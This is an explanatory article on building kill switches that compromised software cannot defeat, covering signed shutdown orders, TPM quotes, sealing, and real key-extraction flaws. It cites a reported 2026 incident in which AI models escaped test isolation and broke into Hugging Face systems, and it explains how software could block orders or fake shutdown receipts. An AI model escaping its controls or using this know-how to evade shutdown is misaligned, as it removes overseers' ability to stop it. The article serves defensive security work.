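# Protecting a kill switch from compromised software with hardware keys

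## The parts of a hardware-protected kill switch

A kill switch stops a computer on command, whatever its programs are doing. For a server in a data centre, the command is usually sent over the network, and software on the server receives it and acts on it. A hardware-protected kill switch moves part of that work into components that the server's software cannot alter. These components hold cryptographic keys, which are used to prove who sent the command and what the server did with it.

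Suppose an operator sends "stop" to a server whose operating system an attacker controls. The message should go from the network card through a driver into the operating system, and then to a small management program that shuts everything down and cuts the power. The attacker's code, which sits on that path, discards the message and replies that the server shut down normally. The operator's screen then lists the server as off, although the server is still running.

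A kill switch that survives this attacker needs authenticity, availability and evidence, and having one of them is no guarantee of the others.

Authenticity means that a shutdown order came from the authority (the person, organisation or server entitled to give it) and that nobody changed it on the way. Each server has to check both. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken over one server could shut down a hundred healthy ones by sending "stop" in the operator's name.

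Availability means that the order takes effect. The operator's "stop" was genuine but achieved nothing because it never reached anything that would act on it. Xu, Huber and colleagues make the same distinction in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*. Many earlier systems relied on attestation, a statement about a device's identity or state that the device signs with a protected key. They write that those systems protect confidentiality and privacy "but not availability". They define their own goal, dominance, as the ability of the owner's server to choose any code and force the device to run it within a bounded time. For a traffic-light controller, they suggest a bound of an hour, and the code might only flash the lights red. A shutdown also needs a deadline, because an order that takes effect next month has failed.

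Evidence lets other people verify that the order took effect. A regulator who demanded the stop may have no access to the data centre and no reason to rely on the operator's screen, which in this case was wrong. If hardware in the server signs a receipt attesting that the machine received or carried out the order, the regulator can check the signature from anywhere.

The question is pressing in 2026 because the compromised software may now be an AI agent. OpenAI reported that in July, during internal cybersecurity tests, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion driven "end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI attributed the behaviour to attempts to solve the test tasks. That falls short of resisting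 a shutdown, but software that can take over other people's machines may also be able to take over the path that a shutdown order travels. Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that no single button can shut such systems down. *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, linked the incident to a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models.

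### The attacker

A hardware-protected kill switch has to work against an attacker who controls the whole software stack and the network connection but has no physical access to the machine. The software stack is everything on the machine that an attacker can change through software: applications, AI models, the operating system, drivers, and any firmware (the low-level code inside components) that accepts updates. It can include the separate control processor that many data-centre servers have for remote maintenance, since that processor runs its own operating system.

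Xu and colleagues consider nearly the same attacker. It runs code at the highest privilege, refuses to cooperate, and may also eavesdrop on messages, tamper with them or block them. They assume the hardware works to specification. They exclude physical attacks because they are concerned with attacks that scale, and an intruder who has to visit every device cannot compromise thousands of them quickly. An AI agent fits this description well because it acts through code and cannot physically reach the hardware, though it might persuade someone who can.

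Xu and colleagues consider an attacker who is weaker in one respect. They assume that nobody can block communication with the devices indefinitely, because network operators detect and repair long attacks. They cite Symantec's observation that in the third quarter of 2015 less than one percent of network-layer denial-of-service attacks lasted more than 24 hours. That figure describes floods of traffic from outside. Code inside a server's own network driver can drop messages for as long as it runs without creating a flood that anyone would notice, so for a kill switch it is safer to assume that blocking can last forever. Xu and colleagues also assume that the server issuing the orders is secure. This is a large assumption, because whoever controls that server can issue orders that every device will accept.

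A hardware-protected kill switch has to treat the entire operating system as untrusted because the kernel, its core, manages memory and devices for every other program, so an ordinary program cannot hide a key from it. Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) note in *PRA-TLS* that designs for isolated regions inside a processor typically treat all outside software as untrusted, including the kernel. In their own protocol, they treat the Linux kernel as trusted, assuming that no attacker can modify it after startup. A kill switch intended for compromised machines cannot make that assumption.

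### Signatures, codes and nonces

A hash function turns any file or message into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, and changing one letter gives an unrelated output. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so comparing hashes is enough to tell whether a copy of an operating system differs anywhere from the approved version.

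A public-key signature uses two mathematically linked keys. The owner signs with the private key and keeps it secret, while anyone may have the public key and use it to check signatures. To sign a shutdown order m, the authority computes the hash H(m) and the signature s = Sign(private key, H(m)), then sends m and s to the server. The server hashes the message it received and computes Verify(public key, H(m), s), which returns true or false. If somebody changed "stop server 12" to "stop server 13" on the way, the hash is different and the check fails.

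NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US standards agency, lists two assurances that a signature gives: the claimed signer signed the message, and nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can use the signature as evidence to a third party. The same signature therefore provides both authenticity and evidence, but not availability, because it cannot ensure that the message arrives.

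Besides the mathematics, signatures depend on the private key staying secret and the server checking against the right public key. An attacker who replaces the authority's public key on the server with their own can then sign orders that the server accepts, so the public key must be protected against change. Quantum computers threaten the signature schemes now in use, and in August 2024 the US government approved two new standards, FIPS 204 and FIPS 205, designed to resist quantum attacks. A public key fixed in hardware for the life of a machine is harder to replace than one in a file, so the builder of a kill switch has more reason than most to start with the newer schemes.

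A message authentication code is an alternative that requires less computation, so it suits small circuits. Both ends share one secret key. The sender computes a tag t = MAC(key, m), and the receiver repeats the computation and accepts the order as genuine if the two tags match. A server that shares a key with the authority can check that an order is genuine, but neither side can prove to a regulator which of them made the tag, because both can produce valid ones. Each machine also needs its own key. Otherwise, a thief who stole one key could forge orders to the whole fleet.

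A signature or code doesn't show when it was made. An attacker can record the receipt from last month's shutdown drill and send it again today with its signature still valid. To prevent this, the authority includes a nonce, a fresh random number used only once, in its message, and the signed part of the receipt must contain the same number. Last month's receipt fails the check because its number is out of date. The nonce must also be unpredictable, which is why Xu and colleagues require a hardware source of randomness in each device. An attacker who could guess tomorrow's nonce could collect a signed reply to it today, while the machine is still behaving well, and keep it until needed.

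Replayed orders are as much of a problem as replayed receipts. For orders, a counter is often more convenient than a random number, because the server doesn't have to send anything first. Every order carries a number, and the server accepts the order only if its number is higher than the last one it accepted. The counter has to be monotonic, meaning it can only go up. If it were a file on the disk, the attacker could set it back and replay an order from an earlier drill.

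### The first code to run

Some piece of code or circuitry has to perform all of these checks, and if the attacker can change it, the checks are worthless. A second component could check the first, but it would need checking too, so the chain has to end at something that nothing else checks. This is the root of trust. It consists of a small hardware component and its first code and keys, which engineers assume behave correctly. NIST's *roots of trust* includes the definition "a starting point that is implicitly trusted".

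The *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium that writes specifications for such hardware, describes roots of trust as elements that one must trust "because misbehavior is not detectable". "Trusted" here refers to a component's position in the design rather than its quality. Certificates and evaluations by outside experts can show a buyer how the manufacturer built the component.

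The root of trust takes effect when the machine starts. After a reset, the processor runs code from a fixed location, often in read-only memory, before any of the attacker's software can run. Under secure boot, each stage verifies the signature on the next stage and starts it only if the signature is valid. Sasaki and colleagues use the common PC version, UEFI Secure Boot, which first checks the program that loads the operating system and then checks the kernel.

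Measured boot is more permissive. Each stage computes a hash of the next one, called a measurement, stores it in protected hardware, and hands over control whatever the hash is. The specification is designed to let a machine enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as the machine reports that state accurately. A remote party can then compare the measurements with the approved values and decide what to do.

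Both methods examine software only as it starts. The Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) describes proof of software integrity "as of boot time". An attacker who later breaks into the running kernel through a bug in approved code leaves the startup measurements unchanged. This is a serious gap for a kill switch, because the machine that most needs stopping may have started with uncompromised software.

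The root of trust also has to protect its secrets after it hands over control. A simple way to do this is with a latch, which software can lock but only a reset can reopen. In the design that Xu and colleagues use, each device contains a secret 256-bit number. The first code to run reads the number, locks a latch that blocks further reads, and derives the device's identity key from its copy. It then erases the secret and the private identity key from working memory before starting the ordinary firmware. Another latch protects the early code by blocking writes to it. An attacker who then takes complete control of the device still can't reach those secrets. Resetting the device reopens the latches, but it also runs the protected early code first, which locks them again.

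### Where the keys sit

A kill switch has keys at two ends: the authority needs one to sign orders, and the machine needs one to sign receipts.

The authority's key belongs in a hardware security module (HSM), which NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* defines as a physical device that safeguards and manages keys and does the cryptographic processing itself. Because the HSM does the processing, a computer can send it a message and get back a signature without the private key having to enter the computer's memory. HSMs are common in payment systems and digital identity schemes, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*. TechTarget's *hardware security module (HSM)* describes several forms, including plug-in cards, network devices, standalone devices kept offline, and cloud services. In a kill switch, the HSM would be on the authority's premises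 or in its cloud account, away from the machine the switch is meant to stop.

The usual component on the machine's side is a trusted platform module, or TPM. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) reported that PCs had been shipping with one on the motherboard for more than a decade. The specification is still in development, and the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* dates the latest version to March 2026. The classic TPM is a separate chip with its own processor and memory, joined to the rest of the computer by a slow connection. Some manufacturers instead run the TPM's code in a special mode on the main processor, which can access the TPM's reserved memory only in that mode. Either way, the operating system can send the TPM commands and read its replies but cannot access its memory.

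The TPM's endorsement key establishes its identity. The key is unique to each TPM and usually comes with a certificate, a signed statement from the manufacturer that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. A second key, the attestation key, signs reports about the machine's state. The TPM uses it only on hashes it has computed itself, after checking that outside data could not be mistaken for one of its own reports. The TPM also contains monotonic counters and the registers that hold startup measurements. Software can add a measurement to a register, but the TPM hashes the new value together with the old contents, so malicious code that runs later cannot replace a record of tampering with a clean one.

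The TPM cannot act on its own. Under the Trusted Computing Group's specification, it performs prescribed actions in response to prescribed commands, which come from the host computer. In the opening case, the attacker's operating system would not pass the order on, so the TPM would do nothing, though its keys would remain intact. The Trusted Computing Group describes the TPM as a component that lets an independent party determine whether a system has been compromised. In some uses it can also help keep a machine from starting, but stopping a machine that is already running is outside its role.

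The machine's key can also sit inside the processor that does the work. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* is an open design for a security circuit that manufacturers build into data-centre chips, including ordinary processors and the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models. The circuit derives the chip's identity from a secret that starts out in fuses, tiny elements that the manufacturer sets once. The hardware moves this secret into a key vault, which the design describes as "not readable by software". Caliptra is designed to protect its most valuable secrets from an attacker at least as powerful as the one a kill switch has to face, one who controls all the changeable code on the chip, including the security circuit's own privileged code.

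Such circuits are already in AI hardware. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, each of its Blackwell GPUs contains a private signing key that the company fuses in during manufacture and never exposes to software, firmware or the host computer. NVIDIA uses the key to prove to customers that their data is on a genuine chip in an unmodified state. Caliptra's core purposes are similar: identity, measurement and signed reports. Neither is an off switch, but a circuit on the same silicon as the processing cores could withhold something those cores need if a designer connected it that way, whereas a TPM on a slow connection could not.

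## How hardware signs a shutdown order and attests to its execution

A shutdown that outsiders can verify involves three signatures from three different keys. The authority signs the order, a hardware security module (HSM) checks it against fixed conditions and countersigns it, and the machine later signs a receipt. The signatures are easy to confuse because hardware may hold all three keys and each signature may refer to the same order.

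The authority's signature shows that someone with access to its key approved the exact wording of the order, but not that this person followed the rules, since the holder can use the key to sign any order. To enforce the rules, the HSM's owner configures it to countersign an order only if the order already has a valid signature from the authority, names a machine on an approved list and expires within, say, ten minutes. The owner can also require approval by several key holders. Machines reject any order without the countersignature, so a thief who has only the authority's key cannot shut them down. This works only while different people control the two keys. If one administrator controls both, an attacker can shut down machines with just that administrator's login.

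A valid order, even with both signatures, is not evidence that a machine stopped. The server therefore signs a receipt with an internal key and sends it back for the authority or a regulator to check.

### One order, field by field

Suppose the authority orders server 12 to stop at 14:00. A component on the server, the receiver, has to check the order and act on it.

| Field | Example | What the check establishes | Where the check runs |
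|---|---|---|---|
| Machine identity | Hash of server 12's public attestation key | The order is for this machine | HSM and receiver |
| Order number | 118 | The order is newer than the last one accepted | Receiver |
| Nonce | 256 random bits | The receipt answers this order | Authority, when the receipt arrives |
| Action | Cut the power | The rules allow this action | HSM and receiver |
| Expiry | 14:10 | The order is still current | HSM and receiver |
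| Authority's signature | Covers the five fields above | The authority approved the order | HSM and receiver |
| Countersignature | Covers the five fields and the authority's signature | The HSM's conditions held | Receiver |

The authority signs the first five fields, m, by computing s₁ = Sign(authority's private key, H(m)). The HSM then computes s₂ = Sign(HSM's private key, H(m ‖ s₁)), where ‖ denotes concatenation. The receiver needs both public keys, stored where the server's software cannot change them.

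The receiver must also run outside the software stack. Otherwise, an attacker could let every check succeed and then not carry out the shutdown. Having the TPM check the signature doesn't solve this. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the TPM2_VerifySignature command checks a signature against a public key and returns the result. The software that called the command receives that result and can ignore it.

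The order number stops an attacker from replaying an order the server has already accepted, and the expiry time stops them from intercepting an order and delivering it much later. Without an expiry time, an attacker could hold order 118 for six months and deliver it when the server is most needed, and the server would accept it because 118 would still be higher than the last number accepted. Expiry times require a receiver with a clock that software cannot set. Otherwise, the attacker can move the date forward a year so that every genuine order looks expired. A receiver without such a clock is safer relying on the number alone. The authority can then cancel an undelivered order by sending a harmless one with a higher number, but the cancellation takes effect only when the server accepts the new order.

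### Giving the machine a signing key

Before an emergency, the authority has to establish which attestation key belongs to server 12. The TPM manufacturer's certificate for the endorsement key shows that the TPM is genuine, but not which computer it is in. An attacker could register a genuine TPM from a spare computer as "server 12", and that TPM would then sign valid receipts for the wrong machine. The Trusted Computing Group therefore also defines a platform certificate, in which an issuer such as the computer's manufacturer certifies that a particular TPM is physically attached to a particular machine.

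The TPM signs receipts with a separate attestation key rather than its endorsement key. *Peacock* (Cochavi Gorelik, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for monitoring startup firmware, explains that the TPM has to generate this attestation key and that the verifier must confirm both keys belong to the same TPM. The separation is partly for privacy, because anyone who saw the endorsement key's signatures in several places could link them to the same computer.

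The authority can use a challenge to check that the proposed attestation key is in the same TPM as the endorsement key. It encrypts a random secret so that only the endorsement key can decrypt it, and ties the challenge to the attestation key's identifier. The TPM returns the secret only if it holds the endorsement key and has that exact attestation key loaded. When the server sends back the correct secret, the authority issues a certificate for the attestation key.

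Data centres already use TPMs to attest servers on a large scale. One open-source system for this is Keylime. Sasaki and colleagues describe how its registrar, running on another machine, checks that each attestation key belongs to the right TPM, and how a verifier then evaluates the reports. Only a small agent runs on the untrusted server, where it collects the measurements and requests signed statements from the TPM.

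### What a quote contains

The TPM's signed statement about the machine's state is called a quote, and it centres on the platform configuration registers (PCRs), which hold the startup measurements. Sasaki and colleagues give the number of registers in TPM 2.0 as 24. Adding a measurement d to a register is called extending it:

PCR(new) = H(PCR(old) ‖ d)

If a register starts at zero and the firmware records measurement A and then B, the register contains H(H(0 ‖ A) ‖ B). An attacker cannot restore an earlier value by adding more measurements, because that would require finding an input that produces a chosen hash. Restarting the machine resets the register to zero, but the protected first code then starts measuring again.

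A quote contains one hash of all the selected registers rather than their individual values, so the authority also needs the log of measurements, which the server keeps in ordinary storage. The authority recomputes the registers from the log and compares the result with the signed hash. If an attacker has removed an entry from the log, the two don't match. The Trusted Computing Group warns that the registers may change between the quote and a separate reading of their values. One remedy is to read them before and after the quote and check that they stayed the same.

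The tutorial *TPM2 Quote* lists a quote's fields as a header, the type of statement, the name of the signing key, extra data from whoever requested the quote, clock information, the TPM's firmware version, and the register selection with its hash. The clock information helps show when the quote was made. It consists of the TPM's clock, a reset count, a restart count and a flag called Safe, which shows whether the clock reading may have gone backwards.

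The nonce goes in the extra data. For a shutdown receipt, the receiver can supply the hash of the whole order, including its nonce, so the receipt cannot be older than the order.

The receiver can also extend a register with the hash of the order before it requests the quote. Every later quote that covers the register then reflects order 118, until a restart resets the register. A record that has to survive a power cut belongs in the TPM's non-volatile memory, which has storage that can be extended in a similar way.

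### Why software cannot write its own quote

An attacker on server 12 could write data in the format of a quote, with the hash of order 118 and a reset count one higher than the real one, and ask the TPM to sign it with the attestation key. But that key is a restricted signing key, so the TPM uses it to sign only hashes that the TPM itself computed.

The protection relies on a fixed header, TPM_GENERATED_VALUE, which the TPM places at the start of every statement about its own state. An attacker can try to get a fake quote signed in three ways.

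- The attacker computes the hash of the fake quote in software and submits it. The TPM returns an error, because it has no proof that it made this hash.
- The attacker gives the TPM the whole fake quote to hash. The TPM finds its own header at the start and returns the hash without the proof that the attestation key requires.
- The attacker removes the header first. The TPM will now hash and sign the data, but the authority rejects it, because a genuine quote always starts with the header.

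The proof is a short code, called a ticket in the specification. The TPM computes it with a secret that never leaves the TPM, so software cannot produce one.

All of this depends on the authority certifying the right kind of key. An unrestricted signing key in the same TPM will sign any hash, including the hash of a fake quote, so its signature is not reliable evidence of the TPM's state, even if its private half is equally safe from theft. During registration, the authority must therefore check the key's attributes as well as its location. The attribute that fixes a key to one TPM is as important as the one that restricts what it signs, because a key that its owner can copy to another TPM cannot identify server 12.

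A quote is also only as reliable as the TPM's own firmware. The version number in the quote comes from that firmware, so malicious firmware could report a false one. SecurityInfoWatch's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* reported that users previously had to assume a TPM was running the expected version. The newer specification ties some keys and data to particular firmware, which lets a verifier check the version cryptographically.

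### What a receipt proves

Restricted keys prevent software from forging TPM state, but they do not prevent it from requesting a genuine quote and then ignoring the order. The TPM does not interpret the extra data. If the attacker's operating system can use the attestation key, it can pass in the hash of order 118, get back a valid quote, send it to the authority and keep running. The quote proves that order 118 reached something with access to server 12's TPM, but not that the receiver accepted the order or that anything stopped.

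Sasaki and colleagues found a similar gap in protected regions inside a processor, where a malicious program can call genuine protected code and still get a valid attestation. Part of their remedy for client programs is to let only one trusted background program use the relevant TPM functions. The Linux kernel enforces that restriction, so an attacker who controls the kernel can remove it.

Comparing quotes made before and after the shutdown provides more useful evidence. Suppose server 12 receives the order at 14:00, loses power a moment later, and starts again at 07:58 the next day so that engineers can inspect it. The same attestation key signed all three quotes below.

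| | 13:55, before the order | 14:00, order received | 08:00, after the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra data | Random nonce | Hash of order 118 | New random nonce |
| Reset count | 41 | 41 | 42 |
| Restart count | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TPM clock | 900 h 0 min | 900 h 5 min | 900 h 7 min |

The TPM's reset count rises after an event that the Trusted Computing Group compares to a reboot. Waking from sleep or hibernation instead raises a separate restart count, so an attacker cannot pass off a short sleep as a full reset. For privacy, the TPM may disguise the absolute counts with a value specific to the key. The authority needs only the change in a count between quotes, which it can still see by comparing two quotes from the same key.

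The counts are evidence about the processor only if the TPM and the processor always reset together. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Main Part 3 Commands* (2011), written for an older generation of TPMs, allows the TPM to be initialised only by a signal that also initialises the rest of the platform. Otherwise, an attacker could reset the TPM alone while a malicious operating system kept running, and then send the TPM the measurements of a clean startup. The current specification contains a similar rule for the processor that makes the measurements. Whether a particular server complies depends on how its manufacturer wired the motherboard.

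Even on a correctly built server, a reset count of 42 doesn't show that the machine stayed off, because Server 12 would report the same count if it had rebooted ten seconds after the order and run all night.

The TPM's clock helps distinguish the two cases because it advances only while the TPM has power. Between the first and last quotes, the authority's clock advanced 18 hours and 5 minutes, but the TPM's advanced only 7 minutes. If the server had rebooted at once, both would have advanced by about 18 hours. The gap is fairly good evidence that the TPM had no power overnight, and that the processor had none either if they share a supply.

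This method relies on the TPM's clock, which can be wrong. The TPM saves its clock only at intervals, so after a sudden power cut the clock may resume from an older value, and the Safe flag then marks the reading as unreliable. The error could hide or imitate a short outage, though it matters less over 18 hours. An attacker could try to exploit it by repeatedly cutting the power before the clock is saved, but each cut would raise the reset count. Some TPMs don't measure time properly at all. Trusted Firmware's *TPM 2.0 service* (2025), which runs as software in a protected part of the processor, uses a counter that advances on each query instead of a hardware clock. On such a machine, the method would give a meaningless answer.

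The evidence also arrives late. Server 12 can sign a receipt before it loses power or after it restarts, but not while it is off. Its silence is equally consistent with a successful shutdown and with an attacker blocking its replies. If a regulator needs proof at 15:00 that the server is off, the proof has to come from another device that still has power, such as a power distribution unit with its own signing key. That device can attest that it switched off an outlet, but not that the server had no second power supply, which many servers have. A receipt from server 12 also cannot show that the software it was running has not been copied to server 40.

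### Making a key depend on an outside signature

Besides reporting on the machine, the TPM can withhold something the machine needs. The creator of a key or stored secret can attach a policy to it, and the TPM will use the key or release the secret only once software has met every condition in the policy. Conditions can include particular PCR values, a time limit or a signature from an outside party, which the TPM checks through the TPM2_PolicySigned command.

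Suppose server 12's disk is encrypted and the TPM releases the decryption key only with the authority's signature. The exchange at each start works as follows.

1. Software on the server opens a session with the TPM, and the TPM returns a fresh nonce.
2. The software sends the nonce to the authority and asks for permission to start.
3. If the authority agrees, it signs a hash that includes the nonce.
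4. The software passes the signature to the TPM, which checks it and releases the disk key.

The tutorial *TPM2 PolicySigned* gives the hash that the authority signs:

aHash = H(nonceTPM ‖ expiration ‖ cpHashA ‖ policyRef)

Here nonceTPM is the TPM's nonce, expiration sets a time limit, and cpHashA is a hash of the one command, with its parameters, that the signature authorises. The authority could use the label policyRef to distinguish "start server" from other kinds of approval. According to the same tutorial, the signer can be a server that has examined the machine's attested state and found it acceptable.

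The TPM checks what the authority signed instead of relying on the software. In TPM reference code published by the Android Open Source Project, the TPM compares the nonce, the command and the time limit with the current session, then recomputes the hash from those values. If the signature is valid, the TPM hashes the condition and the identity of the signer's public key into a running total, the same way it extends a register. If an attacker submits a valid signature made with their own key, the total will not match the one stored with the disk key, and the TPM will not release the disk key.

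The nonce is optional, but leaving it out can defeat the scheme. The worked example in Arch Linux's *tpm2_policysigned* manual page leaves the nonce, command hash and label empty and sets the time limit to zero, so the authority signs only four zero bytes. On a real server, an attacker could save that signature and use it at every later start, and the authority could never revoke its permission. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a signature without the nonce can work in any session on any compatible TPM. Including the nonce ties the signature to one session on one TPM, and the nonce changes after use.

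The authority can also issue reusable permission. If it signs a time limit of −3600, the TPM produces a ticket that software can reuse for an hour without requesting new permission from the authority. After that, the TPM stops accepting the ticket, but programs that are already running continue.

Signed policies can protect the record of orders too. Suppose the receiver keeps the number of the last accepted order in one of the TPM's counters. An attacker can't lower the count by deleting and recreating the counter, because the new one starts above the highest value the old one reached. But a compromised operating system could raise the counter to 200, and the receiver would then reject the genuine order 118 as a replay. A policy that requires the authority's signature for each increase prevents this.

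### Sealing stops the next start

Sealing a secret means storing it so that the TPM releases it only under set conditions. A common condition is that the PCR values match those of an approved startup. If an attacker has replaced the operating system, the values differ and the disk stays encrypted. A policy can require both this match and the authority's signature. The authority can then keep server 12 out of service after a shutdown by not signing, so an attacker has no message to block.

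When a policy requires exact PCR values, a routine firmware update changes the measurements and locks a healthy server out of its own disk. The Trusted Computing Group calls such policies brittle and provides another command, TPM2_PolicyAuthorize, that lets a chosen signer approve new values. For example, the computer's manufacturer could sign the values for each update. The signer's key is then as sensitive as the authority's in this respect, because anyone who holds it can approve the measurements of a malicious system.

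The more serious limitation for a kill switch is that sealing only controls whether the TPM releases the disk key. Once server 12 has started, the operating system keeps the key in main memory to read and write files, and the TPM cannot take it back. If an attacker breaks into the running system, their software can keep running until the next restart, even if the authority withholds every future signature. An attacker who has copied the key from memory can also decrypt the disk after a restart without the TPM. A kill switch that uses sealing therefore also needs a separate way to cut the power, and a new disk key after any compromise.

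### The TPM waits for commands

An ordinary TPM cannot supply that missing part because it acts only on commands from the host computer. Even if an authority encrypts and signs a message for server 12's TPM so that no software can read or alter it, the server's own software still has to deliver it.

The operating system sends the TPM2_Shutdown command before power is cut so that the TPM can save its state. Despite its name, the command does not shut down the computer. The Trusted Computing Group asks platform designers to notify the TPM of every change in the machine's power state, and the reset signal also runs from the platform to the TPM. The TPM is therefore better suited to recording a reset than to causing one.

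Some TPMs have pins that could control other hardware. The change history in the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025) shows that general-purpose input and output pins were added to the PC profile in 2017. A motherboard designer could in principle connect one to the power controller and require the authority's signature to switch it. That would stop software from forging a shutdown, but the host would still have to send the command to change the pin, and a compromised operating system could never send it. A timer that resets the machine unless a valid message arrives avoids this problem, and the 2019 TPM specification added one as an optional feature.

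## Why compromised software cannot forge the signatures, and when it can obtain them

An attacker who controls all the software on server 12 can read every message that passes through it, run any program and send commands to the TPM. But if six premises hold, the attacker cannot sign as the TPM, the HSM or the authority.

1. The private key never leaves the hardware that protects it.
2. The signature scheme is unforgeable, so nobody can produce a valid signature on a new message without the private key.
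3. Each message contains a fresh nonce or order number, and the checker rejects old ones.
4. The attacker cannot replace the public key that the checker uses.
5. The check runs outside the software stack, and so does whatever acts on the result.
6. The hardware signs only what it should.

Suppose the authority receives a receipt for order 118 and the signature passes the check. The check ran on a sound computer with the right public key, so the signature matches server 12's attestation key. The scheme is unforgeable and only the TPM holds the private key, so the TPM must have signed this exact message. The receipt contains the nonce that the authority chose for order 118, so the TPM signed it after the authority wrote the order. The TPM signs only statements it generates about its own state, so the register values and reset counts in the receipt are real. The same reasoning applies to an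 order that reaches the receiver, with the authority and its HSM as the signers.

If one premise is false, the argument breaks at a particular step.

| False premise | What the attacker can do | What a valid signature no longer shows |
|---|---|---|
| The key stays in the hardware | Sign anything, on any computer, until checkers stop accepting the key | That the hardware signed the message |
| The scheme is unforgeable | Sign anything without access to the hardware | That a holder of the private key signed the message |
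| Messages are fresh | Reuse an old message or deliver one late | That the message is about the current order |
| The public key is fixed | Sign with the attacker's own key | Who signed the message |
| The check runs outside the software stack | Ignore the result or report a false one | That the machine will act on the message |
| The hardware signs only what it should | Get genuine signatures on harmful messages | That the signer meant to approve the message |

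An attacker who copies a signing key can keep using it from anywhere, even after the owner disconnects them. An attacker who can misuse the key but not copy it can sign nothing more once disconnected, although messages they already had signed may remain valid.

The key that matters most depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants to keep server 12 running would benefit from a false receipt, which requires the machine's key. Halting a healthy fleet requires signatures from the authority and the HSM.

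### What "unforgeable" means

Cryptographers define unforgeability through a game. A signer generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key. The attacker then chooses a message, receives a valid signature on it, and repeats this as often as time allows, choosing each new message after seeing the earlier signatures. To win, the attacker must produce a message m\* and a signature s\* such that

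Verify(public key, H(m\*), s\*) = true, and m\* is not one of the messages the signer has signed.

The scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power has more than a negligible chance of forging a signature. For common elliptic-curve signatures with 256-bit keys, known attacks on ordinary computers take around 2¹²⁸ steps, or about ten billion billion years at a trillion steps a second. Nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible, so unforgeability depends on the belief that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

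The game gives the attacker more freedom than server 12's operating system has, because the operating system can request as many quotes as it likes but can choose only part of their contents. If a scheme is secure against an attacker who can choose every message freely, collecting genuine quotes will not help anyone compute a new one.

The definition does not count a replayed message as a forgery, nor a harmful message that the signer agreed to sign. The game also assumes that the signer generated the keys properly and that the attacker sees only the finished signatures, not how long the hardware took to make them. Real TPMs have violated both assumptions.

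### Keys recovered from genuine TPMs

Some TPMs leaked their private keys through the time they took to sign. The signature scheme ECDSA uses a new secret random number for each signature, and the signing time on these TPMs varied slightly with that number. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) measured this variation and calculated 256-bit private keys using lattice techniques, which can combine partial information from many signatures. They found the leak in an Intel firmware TPM and in a separate TPM chip made by STMicroelectronics. The chip had a Common Criteria certificate, which requires a formal outside evaluation, but they recovered its key after fewer than 40,000 observations.

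In another test, Moghimi and colleagues recovered a server's private key over a network, without running software on the server, by timing 45,000 authentication attempts. Software on server 12 would have an easier task because it can request quotes directly. At one quote a second, it would collect 40,000 in about eleven hours.

Both manufacturers fixed the flaw. An update stops the leak but cannot make a stolen key secret again, so the authority must also register a new attestation key for each affected machine.

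In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University and their collaborators disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how some chips generated RSA keys that let an attacker calculate the private key from the public key alone. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find the primes can calculate the private key. To save time on small chips, a software library from the manufacturer Infineon chose primes with a special structure, which left far fewer possibilities to search. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about 140 processor-years in the worst case, or less than two months on a thousand processors.

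Infineon's library was in TPMs and smartcards, including Estonia's national identity cards. ROCA did not extract private keys from the hardware, so guarding only against extraction would not have helped. Infineon fixed the library, and owners then had to replace their weak keys.

Other TPM flaws expose data without necessarily revealing a signing key. Neowin's *AMD Ryzen 9000, 8000, 7000 CPUs have a vulnerable TPM-Pluton* describes one, CVE-2025-2884, that let an attacker use malicious commands to read data held in the TPM or make it unavailable. A firmware update fixed the flaw. An unavailable TPM is also a problem for a kill switch, because the machine can't sign a receipt without it.

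### Firmware rollback and the AMD root seed

When a flaw of this kind is found, the authority needs to know which machines have installed the fix. It can ask every machine to attest to its firmware version. An attacker therefore has a reason to run the old version while attesting to the new one. In 2026, two researchers showed that this was possible on a widely used server processor.

AMD's EPYC processors contain a small separate core, the AMD Secure Processor, which signs attestation reports. Customers who rent protected virtual machines use the reports to check the host before they send it data. In AMD's early designs, the core signed reports with the same fixed key for every firmware version, and the version number was just a field in the report. An attacker could install old, flawed firmware, extract the key and sign a report with any version number.

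AMD changed this in its third EPYC generation, code-named Milan, by making the key depend on the version. Fuses in each processor hold a 256-bit secret called the root seed. The permanent startup code hashes the seed repeatedly, more times for older firmware, and passes on only the result. In simplified form, the secret K(v) for version v follows from

K(255) = root seed
K(v − 1) = H(K(v))

Firmware with version number 10 receives K(10). It can calculate K(9) with one more hash, but calculating K(11) would require reversing the hash function. An attacker who takes over old firmware should therefore get only old keys.

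Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from a Milan processor using software alone. They began with a flaw, which AMD had disclosed in 2021, in how the startup code decrypts firmware. AMD's later firmware avoids the flaw, but Milan still accepts the older version, so Shen and Qin could reinstall it and run their own code on the Secure Processor. At this point they had only the old version's keys, which is the limit AMD intended.

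Shen and Qin still could not read the root seed directly because the startup code closes a latch that blocks further reading of the fuses. The latch worked correctly, but in the default configuration firmware could still write to the fuses, and they found two ways to use this access to obtain the seed. One was to replace the public key that the processor uses to check firmware, so that it accepted their own firmware with the highest version number. The other was to infer the seed from how their changes affected the keys derived from it. With the seed, they could sign valid reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not released.

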